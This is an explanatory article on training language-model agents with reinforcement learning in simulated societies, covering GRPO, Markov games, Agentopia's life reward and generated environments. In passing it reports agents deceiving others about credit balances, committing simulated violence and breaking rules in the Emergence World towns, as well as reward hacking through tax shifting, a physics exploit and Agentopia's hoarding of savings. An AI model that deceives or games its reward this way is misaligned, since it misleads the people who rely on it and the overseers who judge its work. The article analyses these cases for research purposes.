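# Simulated multi-agent environments for training language-model agents with reinforcement learning

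## What it means to train agents in a simulated society

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, something scores the result, and a training procedure adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first used the method to fit a model's answers to human preferences and later to improve its reasoning, as Wolfe recounts in *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*. In the simplest version, the model works alone on a problem such as a mathematics question with a known answer.

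An agent here is a language model that acts over many steps by writing text, calling tools (programs it can use, such as a search engine) or sending messages. A simulated society is an environment where several agents interact over time through relationships, roles or an economy. They may trade, argue, vote or form teams, and the outcome determines the score used in training.

### The training loop

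A simulated market town might consist of a database, a set of rules and ten agents. The database holds each agent's money, goods and location, and the rules determine what happens when someone buys flour or opens a shop. The designers give one agent, a baker, the task of ending the month with more money than it started with. Each turn, the baker receives a text describing what it can see (its stock, the prices on display, any messages) and writes a reply that names an action. The program carries out the action, and the other nine agents take their turns before the baker receives its next text. After thirty days, the program gives the baker a score of 1 if it made a profit and 0 if it didn't. The training procedure then uses the score to adjust the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine what text it produces. Training repeats this cycle over many simulated months.

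The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a rule that turns an agent's observations into its next action. For a language model, this rule assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one), given the text so far. A rollout is the record of one month, from start to score. The score of 1 or 0 is the reward, which training pushes the policy to increase. The reward is only a proxy for what the designers want, and a policy can sometimes increase it without achieving that, which researchers call reward hacking. The baker's environment is everything that responds to its actions, including the other nine residents.

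A reward of 1 by itself reveals little about how well the policy acted. If flour was cheap and any baker would have made money that month, a profit is little reason to reinforce the policy's actions. Training therefore uses the advantage, which is how much better a rollout scored than a comparison level called the baseline. A positive advantage makes the actions in that rollout more likely in future, a negative one makes them less likely, and the size of the advantage determines how strongly.

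### From scores to weights

Training methods differ in where they get the baseline. According to Wolfe, most early reinforcement learning on language models used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), while recent work on reasoning relies on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect, and uses the prediction as the baseline. That costs a good deal of memory and computation. GRPO does without the second network. It runs the same task several times and compares the rollouts with one another:

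$A_i = (r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)) / \mathrm{std}(r)$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and the mean and standard deviation cover all the rollouts in the group.

Suppose the baker lives through the same month four times and earns rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, and every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. In the basic form of GRPO, where only the final outcome earns a reward, every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. The update therefore reinforces everything the baker wrote in the first and fourth months, including any careless purchases, and discourages everything it wrote in the second and third, including any sensible decisions.

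If the rewards are instead 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43, so the one success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. A rare success therefore has a stronger effect on the policy than a common one. If all four months earn the same reward, every difference from the mean is zero, so the rewards give the policy no direction, whether the baker always profits or always goes broke.

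GRPO also discourages large changes to the policy in two ways. The objective multiplies each advantage by a ratio, which is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the rollout. Once the ratio has moved beyond a narrow band around 1 in the direction the advantage favours, clipping removes any gain from moving it further. A separate penalty grows as the policy drifts away from a reference copy, usually the model before reinforcement learning began. Both matter because the rollouts come from the old policy, and they are poor evidence about a new policy that differs greatly from it.

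Comparing attempts within a group assumes that their results differ only because of what the model wrote. This holds well for four attempts at one equation, but less well for four attempts at a month in a town, where the neighbours' actions also vary and a baker may owe its profit to a rival that did not open.

### One reward each, or one for all

The mathematics of several decision-makers in one world predates language models. Its central object is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. At each step the world is in some state $s$. Every agent $i$ chooses an action $a_i$ and receives its own reward $r_i$, and the world moves to a next state with probabilities that depend on the current state and on all the actions together. In the partially observable version, agent $i$ sees only its own observation $o_i$, a slice of the state. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *The AI Economist*,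 used this version to model an economy. Each of their agents looks for the policy that maximises the expected value of

$\sum_t \gamma^t r_{i,t}$

where $r_{i,t}$ is agent $i$'s reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expectation runs over the other agents' actions as well as the agent's own. Until someone specifies how the others behave, then, "the best policy" for one agent is generally undefined.

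If all the agents receive the same reward, the model becomes a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *LangMARL* (2026) applies it to teams of language-model agents. Each agent sees its own observations and picks its own actions, and a single function $R(s, a_1, \ldots, a_N)$ gives the whole team its reward. A Dec-POMDP differs from a partially observable Markov game only in this common reward, as *Graph Neural Networks, Deep Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Topic Modeling* (2025) notes. The market town is a Markov game because the baker's profit may be the miller's loss. Five agents repairing a program form a Dec-POMDP if they all score 1 when it runs and 0 when it fails.

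Agents that share a reward have no conflict of interest, but they still have to coordinate. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that a central planner can select one of several equally good joint actions, whereas separate agents may each carry out their part of a different one. In a game from *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), an agent called Alice can either signal "cat" or "dog" with a light, for a possible 10 points, or remove a wall for a certain 5. Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, reasoned that nothing inherent ties a lit lamp to the cat, and then guessed which pairing is usual. Either convention would suit both players, but they have no way of knowing that they have picked the same one.

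### Why the environment keeps changing

For the baker, the other residents are part of the environment, so if they are learning too, the environment changes during training. Such an environment is called non-stationary, because the same action in the same situation can earn a different reward later in training.

Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the effect. If a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and the opponent plays rock 80% of the time and the other two moves 10% each, paper scores 0.8 − 0.1 = +0.7 on average, so training pushes the policy towards paper. But the opponent is also training. If it shifts to playing scissors 80% of the time and rock and paper 10% each, paper goes from the best move to the worst, with an average score of 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7, even though the rules haven't changed.

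Engineers often treat the other agents as part of the environment so that they can apply methods designed for a single learner. According to Garrido-Merchán, this is exact if the other agents' policies stay fixed, but fails when all the agents are learning at the same time. Zheng and colleagues describe the learner's reward function as continuously changing, so behaviour that was once optimal may stop being so. They add that an agent can easily mistake other agents' exploration for randomness in the environment.

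GRPO partly protects against changes in an agent's neighbours as training proceeds, because it compares only rollouts from the same stage. The resulting update is still correct only for the neighbours as they were during those rollouts. Freezing the neighbours restores a fixed target, but the policy then learns to do well against those particular neighbours. When all the agents share one policy, as is common, each update changes the learner and all its neighbours at once.

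### Simulations that people watch and simulations that train

Many simulated societies are built for observation, and the models in them are never updated. *From Individual to Society* (Mou, Ding and colleagues, 2024) surveys this field and describes its purpose as reproducing human behaviour in order to understand and predict it, with language models standing in for the people social scientists would otherwise have to recruit. The best-known example is *Generative Agents* (2023), which placed 25 characters (a count given in *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey*, 2025) in Smallville, a small-town sandbox reminiscent of The Sims. According to *The Energy Society* (2026), each character stored its experiences as text, retrieved the relevant ones, condensed them into more general reflections and planned from these. A character could therefore behave differently on Tuesday because of something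 that happened on Monday, even though the underlying model had not changed.

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger observed experiment that the company Emergence AI ran in 2026. Five towns with identical rules and starting conditions each had ten agents and ran for 15 days, and only the underlying models differed. The agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 all survived, committed no recorded crimes and cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, although an audit of the credit ledger confirmed 18 deceptions, nearly all by agents who begged for credits while hiding a balance. In the Grok 4.1 Fast town, violence and arson spread quickly and every agent was dead within four days. All ten agents in the Gemini 3 Flash town survived, but its crime count rose almost in a straight line. The GPT-5-mini agents committed few crimes, never voted and died out. The fifth town mixed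 all four models, and three of its agents survived. The Grok agents there broke explicit rules in 0.4% of their actions, compared with 4.6% in the Grok-only town. The published figures come from one representative run per town, and Akkil and colleagues decline to rank the models on that basis.

In September 2026 Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* relayed the company's description of a platform where agents "interact, learn and evolve". The agents learned only in the sense that they accumulated diaries, relationships and laws as text that a later prompt could include. The models' weights did not change, so a model whose town died out in four days would enter the next town unchanged. In a training environment, the extinction would produce a low reward and therefore a negative advantage, and the resulting update would slightly change the model before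 it entered the next town.

### A short history, to 2023

Training against other learners began with board games. Self-play means training a policy against current or earlier copies of itself, so the opponent is about the right strength at every stage. TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro described in 1995, used self-play to become the first program to compete with human experts at backgammon. AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero, which also mastered chess and shogi, later combined self-play with search.

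In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) used the term "autocurriculum" for a sequence of challenges that learners generate for one another, rather than one arranged by a researcher. The challenges arise because each agent's adaptation changes what the others must adapt to. The paper notes that this sequence need not produce lasting progress. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, agents can cycle endlessly from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Forgetting causes a similar failure, because old strategies can return once a policy has lost the ability to beat them. Successful self-play systems therefore usually train against a large and varied set of earlier policies as well as the latest one.

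Later that year, in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned +1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker saw any of them; the seekers earned the reverse. The rewards did not depend directly on using boxes or ramps. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in, and within a further 10 million the hiders were locking the ramps at the edge of the play area. The researchers expected no further strategies. But by 380 million episodes, the seekers had learned to exploit a quirk of the simulated physics by climbing from a locked ramp onto a box and riding the box to the shelter. The hiders responded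 by locking every box before they built their shelter.

*The AI Economist* trained agents in a simulated economy. Workers gathered wood and stone, traded, and built houses for income, while a separate learner, the planner, set the tax rate for each income bracket. Workers and planner learned at the same time, so each had to adapt as the other's behavior changed. Zheng and colleagues report that the learned taxes improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16% over a prominent formula from economic theory. The workers also learned to lower their taxes by shifting income between tax periods.

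The hiders and the workers were small neural networks that chose among movements and trades. *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) used language models as the agents instead. It placed 100 of them on a ten-by-ten grid and asked them contentious questions. An agent drafted an answer, its neighbours rated the draft and explained their ratings, and the agent revised it. The researchers turned these exchanges into 169,000 samples for training Alpaca, a model with seven billion weights. The main training objective favoured the highest-rated answer to each question and pushed the others down in proportion to the gap in ratings. The trained model outperformed models trained with existing methods on six alignment tests, which measure how well a model's answers fit accepted social values.

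The society's residents, though, ran on other models (two versions of GPT-3 and GPT-4). Liu and colleagues excluded the trainee's own base model to avoid the degradation that can follow when a model trains on its own output. The trainee learned from transcripts of the society, and its improvement did not change how the residents behaved. Later projects, including *Agentopia* (2026), train the same model that runs the residents.

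### Why train among other agents

One reason to train agents together is that they give each other new problems to solve, which researchers then don't have to write. Leibo and colleagues illustrate this with a one-player version of Go, in which the player places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The solution is to line the edge of the board, and a learner who has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones makes the game hard enough to occupy people for millennia. An agent trained alone is like the solitary player, so researchers must keep inventing new environments by hand. Leibo and colleagues call this laborious task "the problem problem".

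The hide-and-seek results partly support this. Six rounds of strategy and counter-strategy emerged from one simple reward, but fewer appeared when the researchers varied the layout of the world less, so some of the difficulty still came from the designers. Baker and colleagues also tested whether the skills helped in other tasks involving memory, navigation and construction. On several of these tests, the hide-and-seek agents learned faster or finished higher than agents trained from scratch, but the differences were not drastic.

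The other reason is that agents increasingly work alongside other agents. Akkil and colleagues list customer-service fleets, research assistants and agents that manage infrastructure, which all run continuously beside other agents that their operators may be unable to control. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect common technical standards for connecting agents to give rise to an economic layer of agents. In one of their scenarios, two people's assistants want the same holiday accommodation on the same date, and one gives way in exchange for payment that it can spend on its user's other requests. A model that has only trained alone has had no practice at this kind of bargaining, and testing it alone cannot show how it would behave.

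Rule-breaking among the Grok agents fell from 4.6% of actions to 0.4%, a striking sign that the other agents in a town affect how a model behaves, even though the figures come from single runs with only three Grok agents in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues conclude that developers should test models inside realistic mixtures of other models. Justifying training in such mixtures would also require evidence that what a policy learns among one set of agents still holds when those agents change.

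## A society of 100 agents, from simulation to weight update

*Agentopia* simulates ten years in a fictional community of 100 language-model agents. A score called the life reward measures how well each agent's life is going, and the developers then train the underlying model on text from the lives that improved most. Earlier agent societies typically covered a few days, which left little time for a friendship or a career to develop. According to *Agentopia on a Consumer GPU* (Luo, 2026), the main experiments use Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 397 billion weights. The three simulated worlds are an apartment, a school and a workplace.

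### A week in the society

The simulation advances one week at a time. A resident first writes a plan with one slot a day for a solo activity, then contacts other residents to schedule time with them. After the activities play out, the resident reviews its week, and a settlement step updates the numbers that describe its life. A resident hoping for a promotion might plan to study on four evenings and invite a colleague to dinner on the fifth, then note in its review that the colleague seemed distracted.

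A second role, the environment model (Luo's "God model"), decides what each activity achieved, so a resident doesn't get better at its job just by writing "I studied hard". According to *AutoPersonas* (Li, 2026), this model also supplies public events, arranges encounters between residents and revises their profiles once a year. Residents can attempt things that no programmer anticipated, since a language model can judge a poetry reading as easily as a job interview. However, its mistakes become part of the simulated world. If it overestimates what a resident learned in one evening's study, the resident's skills rise, and everything that follows builds on the error.

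Residents hold jobs, earn salaries and spend money. The simulation tracks each resident's money, vitality and four kinds of fulfilment, including mood.

Residents' memory is stored in text files. Each prompt contains the resident's recent weekly diaries and a set of scratchpad files that the resident maintains. Older diaries drop out of the prompt, so a promise made in spring is still there in autumn only if the resident copied it into a scratchpad. Deciding what to write down is part of the policy's behaviour, so training can change it, just as it can change how a resident talks to its neighbours.

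### What counts as a good life

The life reward is meant to mirror human well-being. It adds together a resident's social standing, its fulfilment and the yearly change in its savings:

$R_i = z(S_i) + z(F_i) + z(\Delta M_i)$

Here $S_i$ is resident $i$'s standing, $F_i$ is its fulfilment after penalties, and $\Delta M_i$ is the change in its savings over the year. The function $z$ standardises each quantity the way GRPO standardises rewards. Without that step, savings measured in thousands would outweigh fulfilment measured in tens.

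Standing starts from ratings that residents give one another in private. Privacy removes one motive for flattery, because the person rated never learns who gave what. The simulation then passes the ratings through PageRank, the algorithm that Google's founders devised to rank web pages. A page ranks highly if highly ranked pages link to it, and in the same way a resident gains more from the good opinion of someone whom others think well of. In its textbook form, PageRank finds the scores $p$ that satisfy

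$p_i = (1 - d)/N + d \sum_j p_j w_{ji}$

where $N$ is the number of residents, $w_{ji}$ is the share of $j$'s rating points that goes to $i$, and $d$ is a constant, usually 0.85.

In an invented household of three, each resident divides ten points between the other two. Ana gives Ben 7 and Cleo 3. Ben gives Ana and Cleo 5 each. Cleo gives Ana 9 and Ben 1. Ben and Cleo each receive 8 points, so a simple total would rank them equal. Under PageRank, Ana scores 0.40, Ben 0.31 and Cleo 0.29. Ben ranks above Cleo because most of his points came from Ana, the highest-ranked of the three.

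The mean standing is 0.33 and the standard deviation is about 0.05, so Ben is 0.41 standard deviations below the mean. Suppose that fulfilment after penalties is 50 for Ana, 70 for Ben and 60 for Cleo, and that over the year Ana saved nothing, Ben saved 3,000 and Cleo saved 1,500. Ben is then 1.22 standard deviations above the mean in both fulfilment and savings. His life reward is −0.41 + 1.22 + 1.22, or about 2.0. Cleo's is about −1.0. Ana, whom the others respect most, has the lowest reward, about −1.1.

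The formula also sets a price on spending. In a society of 100, one resident's purchases barely move the averages, so spending an amount $m$ to gain $f$ points of fulfilment changes the reward by roughly

$f/\sigma_F - m/\sigma_M$

where the two $\sigma$ terms are the standard deviations of fulfilment and of yearly savings. If these are 10 points and 3,000, a purchase costing 1,500 takes half a point off the reward and has to add more than five points of fulfilment to be worth making. That exchange rate depends on how widely residents differ from one another. It contains no information about how much people actually value comfort compared with money in the bank.

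PageRank adds competition. Its scores always sum to 1, so one resident can gain standing only if others lose it, even if everyone in the town has become kinder.

### Choosing which lives to learn from

*Agentopia* turns rewards into weight updates by rejection sampling. The model produces many attempts, a score is used to select which to keep, and supervised training on those attempts makes the model more likely to write similar text. *Marathoner* (2026) uses this method for programming. A strong model, Kimi K3, attempted thousands of software tasks, and each attempt earned 1 if the result passed every test and 0 otherwise. The researchers then trained a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, on only the 40,820 successful attempts.

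The training step minimises

$L = -\sum_{k \in K} \sum_t \log \pi(y_{k,t} \mid x_{k,t})$

where $K$ is the set of attempts that passed the filter, $y_{k,t}$ is a token the agent wrote, $x_{k,t}$ is everything it had read up to that point, and $\pi$ is the probability the policy gives the token. Discarded attempts do not appear in the formula at all. GRPO, by contrast, pushes down the probability of what the model wrote in a bad rollout. Rejection sampling never tells the model what to avoid, except indirectly, by making the alternatives more likely.

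A simulated life has no pass-or-fail test, so the filter needs another standard. *Agentopia* compares each resident with its own past. Keeping the residents with the highest rewards would mostly select those who began with good jobs and likeable profiles, and the model would learn little about how to live well from any other starting point. A resident's return is the reward it collects over a stretch of its life, and its advantage is that return minus the return from an earlier stretch. If Ben's return falls from 2.6 one year to 2.0 the next, his advantage is −0.6. If Cleo's rises from −1.8 to −1.0, her advantage is +0.8, so her year is the better training example even though Ben's return is higher.

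GRPO would handle the same problem by starting several copies of Cleo from identical circumstances and comparing them. *Agentopia* reports that a single run of the full society uses 13.7 billion tokens, so a group of four would use about 55 billion before the first update. Comparing a resident with its own history requires no extra runs, because that history is already recorded.

The baseline that takes less compute has a weakness that a group of copies would not, because some of the variation between years is luck. A resident whose year went unusually badly, through illness or an unlucky public event, will probably do better the next year whatever it does, so a filter for the largest improvements will select many such recoveries. The kept text then includes ordinary behaviour that happened to follow a bad year. With enough lives, this dilutes what the model learns but does not necessarily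 bias it toward worse behaviour.

The filter keeps the top 25% of trajectories (recorded stretches of a resident's life) by advantage. A stricter cut would leave cleaner examples, but fewer of them and from fewer kinds of resident. A looser one would let in years hardly better than the year before. Every trajectory that passes the cut carries the same weight, regardless of its exact advantage. This wastes information, but it limits the damage when the environment model gives one resident an absurdly good result.

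The developers chose rejection sampling over PPO, although PPO would have used the full range of advantages. The choice is understandable because PPO needs fresh rollouts after every few updates, and each batch here means simulating more years. PPO also needs a second network, about as large as the 397-billion-weight policy, which would have to predict from a single conversation what a resident's reputation and bank balance will be at the end of the year. Rejection sampling needs only the finished transcripts and a kind of training run that model developers already know how to do.

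The method does not address credit assignment, though. A good year contains hundreds of model calls, including some poor decisions, and the update trains the model to imitate all of them. The method relies on sensible choices being more common in the years that improved than in those that did not.

Half of the training data comes from outside the simulation. A model trained only on the simulation's diaries and dinner invitations would drift towards writing those and could lose skill at other tasks. Plain supervised training lacks GRPO's safeguards against this drift, and the general data serves a similar purpose.

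### Better neighbours, better actors

*Agentopia* reports that, by the simulation's own measures, 24.2% more peers respected the residents after training and 15.9% more liked them. The training selected for social standing, so these gains are to be expected if the method works at all.

A more demanding test evaluated the model outside the society. In *CoSER*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) assembled dialogue from 771 well-known books, with 17,966 characters, and built a role-playing test on it. The model receives a scene and the characters' profiles and motives, then acts the scene out. A second language model scores four qualities of the result, deducting points for flaws. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) defines three of them: anthropomorphism is how far the characters speak and act like human beings, character fidelity is how faithfully they match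 their profiles, and storyline quality is how natural and engaging the narrative is. The fourth is the consistency of the storyline.

Training on simulated lives raised the overall score by 15.6%, anthropomorphism by 23.7% and character fidelity by 16.4%. The test doesn't measure salaries, savings or PageRank, so a resident that had only learned to hoard money would not score higher. It makes sense that anthropomorphism improved most, because it is the quality closest to what years of ordinary social life might teach.

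Training on books is a more direct way to do well on the test. Wang and colleagues trained two versions of Meta's open model LLaMA-3.1 on books, and the larger, with 70 billion weights, matched or beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on their evaluation. The improvement in *Agentopia* came from training on invented residents in an invented community, so it is evidence that training on one kind of role-play transfers to another.

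It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from the life reward. A model may get better at staying in character just from training on thousands of pages written in character, and the headline figure combines this effect with that of selecting the lives that improved. Training a second model on the same number of randomly chosen lives and comparing the scores would separate the two effects.

The choice of test also calls for some caution. Xintao Wang is the first author of both *CoSER* and *Agentopia*, so the team already knew the benchmark well. Researchers also run it in different ways. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) describes the model under test as playing every character in the scene. *Adversarial Closed-Loop Curriculum for Evolving Role-Playing Agents* (2026) has a separate model, GPT-4o, play the dialogue partner and the surroundings for 30 turns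 and also act as judge. Scores from different papers therefore should not be ranked against each other. It is safer to compare scores before and after training under one protocol, and the 15.6% should be read as that kind of comparison.

Language models also did the judging, both during the simulation, when residents run by a language model rated one another, and afterwards, when a language model marked the acting. Wang and colleagues checked their judge against human opinion, which helps, but some of the improvement may still be in a manner that language models rate as human warmth and that people would find less convincing.

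### Richer residents with fewer skills

The training also changed how residents lived. They saved more, and their material fulfilment fell. They spent less time on solo activities, and their skills grew more slowly.

All of this follows fairly naturally from the reward. Savings count directly, while a purchase counts only through the fulfilment it brings, and the relative weight of the two is a by-product of how they were standardised. Where money buys little fulfilment per unit spent, residents who save it score higher, and their diaries are more likely to pass the filter. Time alone is also at a disadvantage, because an evening with friends can improve a resident's ratings, while nobody rates an evening spent practising the piano. Skills do not appear in the reward. They help eventually, perhaps through a better job, but the reward compares one stretch of life with the last and so favours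 whatever helps soon.

Whether to call this learning or reward hacking depends on which part of the behaviour one considers. One reason to call it learning is that the residents exploited no fault in the program. They saved money and saw friends, as the designers meant them to be able to do, whereas the hide-and-seek agents that rode a box across the play area exploited a flaw in the simulated physics. A person who knew their life would be graded on reputation, contentment and savings might sensibly make the same choices as the residents. The social improvement also carried over to a test that gave no credit for reputation, contentment or savings.

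The savings are harder to defend, because money contributes to well-being mainly through security and what it can buy. Residents with growing balances and declining material fulfilment have improved the measure while getting less of what it was meant to capture. This is a mild case of reward hacking caused by the formula. The designers counted money twice, as savings and through the comforts it buys, and the residents favoured savings because they were easier to increase.

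The slower skill growth points to a different fault. A resident that stops studying to attend more dinners may be happier this year but stuck in the same job in year ten. Over a whole decade, the reward should reflect some of that harm through lower savings, but comparing shorter periods hides it. Scoring the same lives over longer periods should reduce the slowdown if short comparisons caused it, but would change little if the cause was leaving skills out of the reward.

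Rejection sampling probably limited these tendencies. It trains the model only on a selection of its own outputs, so some residents must have been thrifty and sociable before training, and the update made such residents more typical. A method that optimised the same reward over many rounds would be more likely to reach extremes, such as a resident that buys nothing. Repeated rejection sampling would also move in that direction, since each round starts from the habits selected in the previous one.

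A straightforward experiment could settle much of the argument. It would remove savings from the reward, so that wealth counts only through what it buys, and retrain from the same starting model. If residents went back to spending but kept their improvement in acting, that would show that the saving was a by-product of the reward formula and that the social skill was real.

### Cost, limits and a version for one graphics card

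A full run uses 13.7 billion tokens across 567,000 model calls, an average of about 24,000 tokens per call. Each resident accounts for 567 calls per simulated year. Most of the tokens are presumably input (profiles, diaries, scratchpads and earlier messages), because a weekly plan takes up only a small fraction of 24,000 tokens.

Li lists limits that the paper acknowledges. Residents act in turns, whereas people perceive and respond continuously. The models still hallucinate. The numbers that govern money and fulfilment are hard to match to any real society, and the social feedback comes from AI models instead of people. The last two limits bear most directly on training, because a policy learns whatever behaviour the numbers and feedback reward, even if they are unrealistic.

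Li's own work also raises a concern about repetition. In one experiment, eight different models each generated 40 days of a character's life, 1,600 events in all. Within a moving five-day window, actions repeated a category at an average rate of 95.2% to 97.6%, depending on the model. Each day's events went into the context for the next, and the characters settled into routines. Li argues that weekly or yearly summaries can conceal this, since a life may sound eventful in outline while its days are nearly identical. The experiment did not use *Agentopia*, and Li's company has a product meant to reduce such repetition, but the same problem could easily appear in the weekly diaries of a long simulation.

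Luo provides some direct evidence from a smaller, adapted version of the apartment world, run on a single consumer graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory. Five residents and the environment model all used Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, compressed to four bits per weight. Two runs completed the planned 52 weeks, each taking 33 to 40 hours. The third stopped after 50 weeks, when a prompt reached the limit of what the model could read.

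At that pace, the full experiment's thousand resident-years would take the card nine to eleven months if the time scaled proportionally, which Luo did not test. The port includes only the simulation, so it shows that a hobbyist can run a small society for a year but provides little evidence about whether a hobbyist could train a model on it.

Luo changed the design in several places. The program now stores memories itself instead of relying on residents to keep their own scratchpads. It keeps full logs for the latest five weeks, and the environment model condenses older weeks into summaries of about 200 words, then later shortens those summaries to milestones of about 50 words. The summaries appeared on schedule in all three runs, though Luo cautions that producing a memory doesn't prove that a resident used it.

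The port also gives each resident scores for physical and mental health, which the environment model adjusts every week. Physical health started at 80 out of 100 and finished at 93 or higher for every resident in every run. Nobody died or came near a warning threshold. These scores were not part of the reward, but they illustrate a risk for any reward that depends on a model's judgments of this kind. If the environment model lets nearly everyone flourish, the scores cluster near the top and contain little information about who acted well.

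About 10% of the activity records had at least one missing field, but repetition was the larger problem. In early tests, the residents' weekly reflections became identical in wording after three to five weeks, and this stopped only when Luo began varying the review questions. In a ten-week run that kept the original's single solo slot per day, 57.6% of the usable solo entries were exact copies of others by the same resident. Dividing the day into four blocks reduced this to 10.1%, though Luo ran each version only once. A model with 397 billion weights may well repeat itself less. Repetition is a danger for rejection sampling because the filter is based on how a year turned out. A resident that prospered while writing the same sentence every week would pass, and the model would then train on that sentence dozens of times.

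## Who computes the world: programs, databases and language models

A training environment has to compute the result of each agent's action. In *Agentopia*, a language model does this. Many other environments use ordinary software, written in advance by people or, increasingly, by language models. Suppose the baker in the market town orders ten sacks of flour but can afford only six. A program compares the price with the baker's balance and refuses the order. A language model simulating the town could overlook the shortfall and give the baker all ten sacks.

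### Rules written by hand

In a hand-written environment, fixed code uses the current state and an action to compute the next state and the text the agent sees. The hide-and-seek world, *The AI Economist* and ALFWorld, where an agent does household chores by typing commands, all work this way. Each step takes very little compute, and the same action in the same state gives the same result unless the designers add randomness.

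Programmed environments take a lot of work to write. τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves the customers of an airline and a shop, has two environments, and its successor τ²-bench has three, according to *Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The people who write them also make mistakes. The seekers that rode a box into the shelter exploited an error in the physics code, and the maintainers of several well-known benchmarks have had to correct tests that misjudged agents' work. But faulty code goes wrong in the same way every time, so someone can find the error and fix it.

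### A thousand generated applications

Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 write the software instead. Starting from 100 popular websites, the model proposed 1,000 applications, such as a shop, a clinic's appointment system or a marketplace for pet sitters, and ten tasks for each. The tasks determine what each application must contain. If one task is to cancel an order, the application needs a database table of orders with a status column, at least one order to cancel, and a tool that changes the status. GPT-5 wrote these pieces in turn, along with code to help check whether each task succeeded. Whenever a piece crashed, GPT-5 was given the error message and tried again, up to five times. The average application has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code, and generating 100 of them cost about $57.

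During training, the agent sends a tool call, the environment's code reads or changes the database, and the agent receives the result as text. Every rollout gets its own copy of the database, so 1,024 rollouts can run at once without interfering with one another.

GPT-5.1 inspected 100 of the generated applications, found bugs in 74 of them, and judged 14% of the tasks impossible to complete. Many of the bugs came from tools that did not handle unusual inputs. In training, about 4% of rollouts hit a runtime error. A task that no attempt can complete mostly wastes computation under GRPO, which learns from differences in reward between attempts. A bug that blocks one legitimate approach but not another does more harm, because the policy learns to avoid an approach that would work elsewhere.

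Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights, on 526 of the applications and tested them on three benchmarks built by other teams. For comparison, they also trained the same models on the same tasks and tools, but with GPT-5 simulating the tools' replies. On BFCLv3, which tests whether a model calls software functions correctly, the 8-billion-weight model scored 53.8 before training, 65.9 after training in the generated applications, and 52.5 after training with GPT-5's simulated replies. Training in the generated applications gave higher overall scores on all three benchmarks at all three sizes, although the largest model's lead on BFCLv3 was only 2.5 points. The variety of applications also mattered, since training on just ten made the smallest model considerably worse.

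The paper attributes this lead to the database, which keeps the world consistent. Another of its experiments suggests that much of the lead comes from how the agents were judged during training. In the main runs, a GPT-5 judge saw what had changed in the database. When the judge saw only the transcript, the three models, from smallest to largest, scored 51.9, 55.5 and 65.4 on BFCLv3. Training in the simulated applications produced similar scores of 55.5, 52.5 and 67.7. The database may therefore help mainly because it leaves evidence of what the agent did, which a simulated application does not.

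### A language model as the environment

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OCCUBENCH*, give a formal definition of a language environment simulator. It is a model that turns the current state and the agent's action into a new state and a reply:

$f_\theta(s_t, a_t; c) = (s_{t+1}, o_{t+1})$

Here $a_t$ is the agent's tool call, $o_{t+1}$ is the reply it receives, $s_t$ is the state of the world, and $\theta$ is the weights of the model that simulates the world. The configuration $c$ has four parts: a system prompt with the world's rules, a list of the tools and their arguments, the initial state, and notes on what each part of the state means (for example, that a hotel's remaining rooms decrease after each booking). The same formula could describe a program, but here there is no separate record of $s_t$. The model tracks the state only through the conversation in its context window, so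 it has to infer how many rooms are left from the bookings in that conversation.

When a language model simulates the environment, new worlds take very little work to set up. OccuBench covers 100 professional scenarios, including emergency triage and customs processing, where agents have no public software to practise on. Designers can also make a world harder by changing the prompt. A few extra lines made the simulated tools return incomplete data without warning, and the average success rate of nine models fell from 67.5% to 53.4%. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses simulated environments to train agents. Its environment model learned from more than 10 million recorded interactions with real environments, and it can follow instructions such as to simulate a computer whose disk is nearly full. The Qwen team reports that agents trained in simulations with targeted difficulties outperformed agents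 trained only in real environments.

A world simulated by a language model is expensive to run because every action requires a call to the model. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Simia, a framework in which OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini serves as both environment and scorer. At each turn, o4-mini receives the tool descriptions, the expected reply format, the conversation so far and one example of a completed task, then writes the tool's output or an error message. At the end, it reads the whole attempt and gives a reward of 1 or 0. With 16 attempts per task and up to 40 turns per attempt, a single task can require 640 simulated replies.

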